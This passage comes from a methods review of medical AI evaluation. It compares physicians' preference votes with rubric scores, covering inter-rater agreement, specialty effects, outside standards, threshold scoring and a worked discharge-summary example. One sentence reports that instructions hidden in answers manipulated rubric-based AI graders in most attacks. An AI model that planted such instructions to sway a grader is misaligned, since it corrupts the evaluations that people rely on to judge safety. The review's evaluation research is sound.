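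Lyu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47. With only two options, 70% agreement would normally give a kappa of at most about 0.40, so the physicians may also have been able to declare ties.

The 111 physicians in the project came from many specialties, with surgery and internal medicine the largest. The agreement figures aren't broken down by specialty, so we can't tell whether surgeons agreed more with each other than with other physicians. The figures do show that votes and scores from different physicians will often conflict on individual answers, whatever their specialties, though scattered conflicts should mostly cancel out in the totals.

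The physicians agreed with the original users 60% to 64% of the time, less often than they agreed with each other. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences, which is plausible because a patient may not notice a missing warning. But careless voting by users would also lower agreement, even if both groups wanted the same things. A stronger test would check whether the groups disagree in a consistent direction, for example whether users more often choose the reassuring answer.

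Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, examined whether physicians' preferences differed by region and experience. They asked 52 physicians to rank answers from GPT-4, Meta AI and a verified physician to medical questions posted on Reddit. GPT-4 had the best average rank (1.63, where 1 is best), followed by Meta AI (1.83) and the physician-written answers (2.53). GPT-4 beat the physician's answer in 118 of 150 comparisons.

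The physicians' answers came last in every region and at every level of experience. Even respondents with more than 15 years in practice gave them an average rank of 2.62. In the MIND study, by contrast, four younger psychiatrists accounted for the whole preference for ChatGPT, but both answers in that study came from language models and were much closer in quality.

The order of the two language models was less stable. GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons with Meta AI, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 65%. Meta AI was slightly ahead in Europe and in a category called "Americas", each of which contained only one physician. The paper gives two different average ranks for Meta AI in Europe, 1.33 and 1.67. Brooks and colleagues did not formally test for differences between groups because the groups were so small.

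The survey had no rubric, so it can't show whether physicians prefer answers that a rubric would score lower. It recorded physicians' specialties but didn't compare them. Still, like the amyloidosis study, it suggests that different kinds of physician will choose the same answer when the gap between answers is large.

### Measuring the effect of specialty

Specialty may explain much of a reversal or almost none of it. Surgeons and family physicians differed by 38 percentage points in the CLR-voyance study, but individual taste and different cases could explain the whole gap. Cardiologists and non-specialists differed by 2.5 points when they judged the same answers. Specialty probably matters most when two outputs are close in quality but differ in length or style, because the choice then depends on what the evaluator wants.

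The number of physicians matters more than the number of votes. Suppose preference rates vary between physicians in the same specialty with a standard deviation of *s* percentage points, and a study recruits *n* physicians from each of two specialties. If each physician judges many pairs, the margin of error on the difference between the specialties is about:

1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

The range among non-specialists in the amyloidosis study suggests that *s* could be around 20 points. With two physicians per specialty, the margin of error would then be 39 points, slightly more than the difference in the CLR-voyance study. It would be about 18 points with ten physicians per specialty and about 10 with thirty.

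Each physician should also judge cases from both specialties. Feng and colleagues matched physicians to questions in their own field, so the judges were better qualified, but the effect of the rater's specialty can't be separated from the effect of the case's. Suppose surgeons and family physicians both judged spine and obesity cases. If only the surgeons preferred exhaustive answers, and did so on both kinds of case, that would suggest the preference comes from the surgeons. If both groups preferred exhaustive answers only on spine cases, the cases would be the better explanation.

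To test whether specialty is linked to disagreement between preference and rubric scores, a study would need every physician to vote on both outputs and score both on the same criteria. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this than most studies. In it, 37 physicians with different levels of expertise scored and ranked analyses of nine cases, some written by physicians and others by language models. The cases came from several specialties, but nine are too few to compare how each group of physicians judges each kind of case.

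An experiment could separate the effect of setting from that of specialty by varying the setting described in the question. Researchers could tell half the physicians that the patient is in a large hospital and the other half that the nearest scanner is two hours away, then show everyone the same two answers. If the exhaustive answer lost votes only in the second group, the cause would be the setting the physicians had in mind, not their specialty.

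## Deciding which result to trust

When experts prefer one model but another has a higher average rubric score, which result to trust depends on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe enough to use needs to know how often it makes dangerous errors. A clinic choosing between two safe models needs to know which one its staff would rather work with, and a developer needs to know what to fix.

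### Matching the measure to the decision

When clearing a system as safe, the failure rate on criteria where an error could hurt a patient matters most. Preference votes don't measure this, because one answer can win even when both are bad. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 difficult cases, most of them with X-rays or scans. An orthopaedic surgeon passed or failed each answer, and a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed the grades. An answer to an open question passed if following it would be acceptable care. The two best systems passed only 8 of the 32 cases, but a preference contest would still have ranked one of the seven first. The team picked cases it expected the models to fail, so these rates don't predict performance on ordinary patients.

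A clean record on a small sample isn't enough to clear a model either. If a model makes no dangerous errors in *n* cases, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 40 clean cases, the rate could still be as high as about 7%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean cases.

Once two models have passed safety checks, the preferences of the intended users are a better guide than a rubric average, since clinicians may not use a tool they dislike. For a discharge summary, the users include the family physician who receives it as well as the hospital doctor who signs it. Users' votes in a survey may still differ from their choices at work. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that physicians might rate the same answer differently while treating a patient.

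Criterion scores are the most useful measure for a developer. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria. On average, the models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case. These scores show a developer where the answers fell short, which a win rate of, say, 45% wouldn't.

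### The best case for each method

The strongest evidence for preference comes from law. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers judged AI outputs on 30 legal tasks, both by scoring them with rubrics and by choosing the better of two. The researchers had prompted models to produce three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. Rankings from the lawyers' choices had an average Spearman correlation of 0.908 with that order, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores, and choosing took less than half as long as scoring. Individual choices matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, and individual rubric scores 54.2%, so preference did well largely because errors cancelled out across many choices.

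*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and software grade legal answers, objects that the three levels differed on every quality at once. A general impression is enough to pick out an answer that is better at everything. Reversals tend to arise when each answer is better at something different, which this experiment didn't test. The researchers also hadn't validated their rubrics against graded answers, so the poor result may be due to these particular rubrics rather than to rubrics in general.

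The best argument for rubrics is that they record why an answer passed or failed. *SoK* argues that preference, as currently used, is better suited to leaderboards than to exams, because examiners have a duty to give reasons. A hospital that rejects a model may need to give reasons too. Teams can also apply a rubric to every new version of a model, while preference votes on the old version soon go out of date.

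But a rubric can miss a serious error that its author didn't foresee, and automated graders can also be manipulated. According to *SoK*, instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attacks on average.

A rubric average may also disagree with the same expert's view of whether an answer is acceptable. Sharma and colleagues argue that this happened with DeepSeek Vision, which tied for third on accuracy but tied for last on cases passed. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek's reported weighted average of 2.24 out of 5 is the lowest of the seven, which agrees with its pass rate. Its printed criterion scores would also give a weighted average of 2.59, not 2.24, so the two figures must cover different sets of answers.

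### Outside standards

Preference votes and rubric scores are both opinions about a text. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that rubric scores don't measure what happens to patients, and preference votes don't either. An outside standard is a result that someone can check without asking experts which answer they prefer.

One such standard is diagnostic accuracy. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), two physicians compared the possible diagnoses suggested by a system called AMIE with each patient's final diagnosis. Separately, blinded physicians rated the quality of its diagnoses and treatment plans. With both measures, researchers can check whether the answers physicians rate highly also contain the right diagnosis. A final diagnosis is less useful for judging a treatment plan. Sharma and colleagues used each patient's documented treatment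 as their standard, but a record that one plan worked doesn't prove that another would have failed.

Errors in real care are closer to what a hospital wants to know. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) examined errors in clinic visits where a tool called AI Consult gave clinicians alerts. Over time, clinicians with access to the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before it alerted them. But physicians decided what counted as an error, so this measure is only partly independent of expert opinion.

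The edits a draft needs are easier to record. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) recorded whether supervising physicians accepted an AI-drafted message to a patient, accepted it with edits or rejected it. But a busy physician may accept a flawed draft, and some edits change only the style.

Patient outcomes matter most, but measuring them takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of serious harm from 2% to 1%, a trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group.

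### DistillNote's test of usefulness

In *DistillNote*, Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025) compared experts' opinions of AI summaries with how well the summaries worked for predicting heart failure. They produced three kinds of summary for 64,734 hospital admission notes: a one-step summary, a structured one in four parts, and a distilled one that condensed the structured version further. They trained language models to predict from each kind whether the patient had heart failure.

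The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with heart failure than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The full notes, which averaged 412 words, gave an AUROC of 0.938.

| Summary | Average length | Clinicians' average rank (1 is best) | AI judge's average score (out of 5) | AUROC |
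|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 262 words | 1.67 | 3.93 | 0.927 |
| Structured | 195 words | 2.00 | 3.73 | 0.921 |
| Distilled | 87 words | 2.33 | 3.81 | 0.900 |

The clinicians' order matches the AUROC order, while the AI judge put the distilled summaries second. The match is only weak evidence that clinicians can tell which summaries are useful. Two doctors compared summaries of 18 notes, none of their preferences was statistically significant, and a random order of three items would match one time in six.

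The doctors and the AI judge both ranked the distilled summaries best for avoiding invented facts, but these summaries were the worst for prediction. Both results can be true because a short summary has less room for invented facts and diagnostic details alike. A hospital worried about false statements in the record might choose the distilled version, while one that wants to flag patients at risk of heart failure might choose the one-step version.

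AUROC is also an incomplete measure of these summaries. One of the three prediction models did unusually badly with the distilled version (0.873, against 0.917 and 0.911 for the others), which accounts for much of the gap. A different language model wrote the distilled summaries, so length may not be the only cause. The test also covers only one diagnosis, so a summary could leave out a penicillin allergy without affecting AUROC.

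### Reversing votes that contradict scores

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine or adjust the two measures. MOOVE's adjusted leaderboard reverses a vote if the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This assumes that the scores are right when the two conflict.

The rule fails when the two criteria conflict, because it always picks the answer the clinician didn't choose. Suppose a clinician gives answer A +2 for accuracy and +1 for harmlessness, and answer B −1 for accuracy and +2 for harmlessness. If the clinician votes for A, the rule picks B because B is more harmless, and if the clinician votes for B, it picks A because A is more accurate.

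Under the rule in the paper's methods section, a one-point difference between two good answers is enough to reverse a vote, even without a conflict. A figure caption describes a narrower rule, which overrides a vote only when clinicians have flagged an answer as unsafe or inaccurate. Some reversals depend on accuracy scores, and MOOVE's clinicians agreed less on accuracy than on harmlessness. The rule also doesn't change the vote when both answers score −1, so an unsafe answer can still win.

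A simpler adjustment would count a win only if the chosen answer passes every critical criterion, and record no winner if both answers fail. Preference would then decide only between acceptable answers. Elhassan and colleagues also recommend reporting failure rates directly, so that a single ranking doesn't hide the conflict.

### Accepting only rubrics that match preference

The developers of Hyperscribe, the note-taking agent described earlier, made the opposite assumption. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, describe the test that each clinician's rubric had to pass. Software used the rubric to score the clinician's best and worst notes three times each. The team accepted the rubric only if:

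highest score of the worst note < lowest score of the best note

If the best note scores 80, 78 and 82 and the worst scores 60, 65 and 79, the rubric fails, because the worst note's 79 is higher than the best note's 78.

Clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and 3,060 passed a test that removed any rubric that failed to separate the best note from the worst. The team used 1,646 of those, two for each of 823 cases. With these rubrics, the best note outscored the worst by a median of 82.9 points out of 100. The large gap shows that the rubrics capture their authors' choices, but the test had already selected rubrics that separate the two notes.

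The test could also reject a rubric whose result is better than the expert's. For example, a clinician might pick a polished note as the best without noticing a wrong dose. A rubric that heavily penalises wrong doses would then fail the test for giving that note a low score, even though the clinician missed the error.

A more independent check is to measure how well two clinicians' rubrics agree on other notes. For each case, Shah and colleagues used both rubrics to rank ten notes. The median Kendall's tau was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions of Hyperscribe and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.40 means the rubrics put 70% of pairs of notes in the same order. The rubrics therefore seem to reflect both a shared standard and each author's taste. Agreement probably fell because the notes improved (median scores rose from about 84% to 95%), leaving smaller differences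 to rank.

On the last three versions, rubrics written by a language model agreed with clinicians' rubrics about as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.42 to 0.46). They cost about 2 cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. This makes them attractive for routine testing, but both kinds of rubric could miss the same problems. Both kinds also measure only how faithfully a note records the consultation, so a note that accurately records bad care can get a perfect score.

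### Replacing average credit with a threshold

Zheng and colleagues wanted to stop answers from earning credit for a few scattered points. Their score gives nothing to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria, and partial credit above that. For an answer that meets *s* criteria:

score = 100 × max(0, *s* − 9) / 21

Nine criteria earn 0%, ten earn 4.8%, fifteen earn 28.6% and thirty earn 100%.

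To set the threshold, the team had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians mark the answers. The answers met an average of 10.19 criteria, which the team rounded to 10. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score zero. GPT-5.1, which marked the models' answers, was also stricter than the physicians. In a separate check, it accepted 36.9% of criteria, while two groups of physicians accepted 51.0% and 54.3%.

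The threshold didn't change the ranking of the eleven models, and it lowered their scores by 19 to 22 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that many answers earn isolated points without reaching the threshold, but the formula alone would produce a drop of about that size. For example, GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of criteria, or about 15.6 per case. If every one of its answers had met exactly that many, all would have cleared the threshold, and its score would have been 31.6%, close to the 32.9% it received.

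The threshold also doesn't work as a safety check. All 30 criteria count equally, so an answer can pass while omitting a critical warning. Zheng and colleagues say their criteria can't replace a complete safety audit. A team that needs one could require answers to meet specific criteria, as a veto rule does.

### Taking order from votes and scale from ratings

In their painting study, Zhao and colleagues took the order of the paintings from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings, in three steps:

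1. They selected anchors, which were paintings that experts had rated consistently, at levels from low to high.
2. They estimated each painting's strength, *q*, from the comparisons, while pulling the anchors towards their rated levels.
3. They converted strength into a score from 1 to 5 with an S-shaped curve, choosing the constants *a* and *b* to fit the anchors: score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(*aq* + *b*))).

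Two ways of estimating strength gave nearly identical scores, with a correlation of 0.994. The average difference between them was 0.157 points, which grew to 0.282 without the anchors. The close agreement shows that the method is stable, but both estimates used the same votes and anchors, so any mistakes in those would affect both.

In medicine, the anchors could include answers that every physician considers unsafe. A leaderboard would then show whether the top model is acceptable or merely better than its rivals. But votes would still determine the order, so a polished answer with a wrong dose would get a high combined score if clinicians tended to prefer it. The method is therefore better suited to choosing between safe models than to deciding whether a model is safe.

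### Working through a reversal

None of these repairs reveals why a particular reversal happened. A team can look for the cause by checking the cheapest explanations first.

Suppose a hospital is comparing models A and B for drafting discharge summaries. Twenty hospital doctors and ten family physicians each compare the same 40 pairs of summaries and score both summaries from 1 to 5 for accuracy, safety, completeness and clarity. A wins 600 of the 1,200 comparisons, loses 360 and ties 240. But B has the higher average rubric score, 4.30 to A's 3.95.

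1. **Same cases and raters.** The physicians also scored A on 20 intensive-care cases that B never received. A averaged 3.55 on those and 4.15 on the 40 shared cases, so B's real lead is 0.15, not 0.35.
2. **Intervals.** After allowing for repeated physicians and cases, A's lead in votes is 20 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 35) and B's lead in scores is 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25). Neither interval includes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
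3. **Ties.** A wins 62.5% of the votes if the hospital drops the ties. Even giving every tie to B would only make the models level, so the treatment of ties can't explain A's lead.
4. **Differences by criterion.** A leads by 0.1 on accuracy and 0.4 on clarity. B leads by 0.2 on safety and 0.9 on completeness. In 25% of the votes for A, the physician had given B the higher average, compared with 5% the other way round, so many physicians aren't weighting the criteria equally.
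5. **Weights.** If the other three criteria share the remaining weight equally, A leads only when completeness has less than 10% of the total. The hospital now has to ask whether its physicians really care so little about completeness.
6. **Specialty.** Hospital doctors prefer A by 60% to 20%, but family physicians prefer B by 50% to 30%. A won overall partly because the panel had twice as many hospital doctors.
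7. **Written reasons.** Hospital doctors say that A's summaries are quick to check. Family physicians complain that A leaves out changes to patients' medication.
8. **Outside standard.** A pharmacist compares the summaries with prescribing records. A omits a medication change in 10 of the 40 cases and B in 2. In one case both do, which leaves nine omissions by A alone and one by B alone (p = 0.02).

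Up to the fifth check, the hospital could reasonably have chosen A because its physicians preferred it. The specialty check changes that because family physicians are the ones who rely on the summaries after a patient goes home. The pharmacist's count is a reason to reject A even if every hospital doctor likes it.

B isn't ready for unsupervised use either. With two omissions in 40 cases, its true omission rate could be as high as about 17%, so someone should still check the medication list in every summary.

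A different result at one of these checks could have changed the hospital's choice. If the interval for the score difference had included zero, the hospital would not have established that there was a reversal to explain. If the pharmacist had found two omissions from each model, the complaint about missing medication would have carried much less weight, and the choice would have depended on whose preferences mattered more. If A had omitted nothing and B had omitted ten changes, the hospital should have chosen A despite its lower rubric average.

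### A study design that collects both judgements

A study could test several of these explanations together by recruiting 32 hospital doctors and 32 family physicians and having each of them both vote on and score 24 pairs of answers. Researchers would randomise three things:

- **Order.** Half the physicians in each specialty vote on all their pairs and then score them, and half do the reverse. Comparing the votes of the two groups would show how much scoring changes a vote, and comparing their scores would show how much voting changes a score.
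- **Tie option.** Half of each of these groups must pick a winner. The others can also choose "about equal" or "both unacceptable". *ResearchQA* (2025) offered experts a similar choice between "Tie" and "Both bad", which keeps two good answers separate from two bad ones.
- **Cases across specialties.** Researchers assign cases at random, so that both specialties judge the same mix of hospital and family medicine.

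The tie option could matter a great deal. When Feng and colleagues let physicians answer "about equal", OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons and lost in 14.7%, which leaves about 40% rated equal. The Davidson model, which they used in an exploratory ranking, extends Bradley–Terry to include ties:

P(tie) = *v*√(*AB*) / (*A* + *B* + *v*√(*AB*))

Here *A* = exp(*a*) and *B* = exp(*b*), with *a* and *b* as in Bradley–Terry, and *v* measures how readily physicians declare ties. If the models are equally strong, a *v* of 1.33 gives a 40% chance of a tie. Researchers should count "both unacceptable" separately, because it means both models failed.

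Half the pairs should be ordinary model answers to cases with a confirmed diagnosis. In the other half, researchers should make the qualities conflict, for example by planting a wrong dose in the better written answer. This would address the objection to *JudgmentBench*, where the best answer was meant to be better at everything, and would provide a standard that doesn't depend on either judgement. Showing each physician a few pairs twice would reveal how often they change their vote on the same pair. Asking physicians to guess which model wrote each answer, much as the AMIE researchers did, would test the blinding.

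The main outcome would be how often physicians vote against their own rubric averages. If that rate varies between physicians with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the study could estimate the effect of order, the tie option or specialty to within about 7 points. Estimates of whether one effect depends on another, such as whether order matters more without a tie option, would be half as precise.

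The planted errors would show whether to trust the votes or the scores on safety. If physicians vote for the answer with the wrong dose but give it a failing safety score, a hospital should rely on the scores to catch such errors. If they vote against it but still give it high scores, the rubric needs a better safety criterion. If neither the votes nor the scores reflect the error, the hospital needs a separate check, such as a pharmacist's review, whichever model it chooses.
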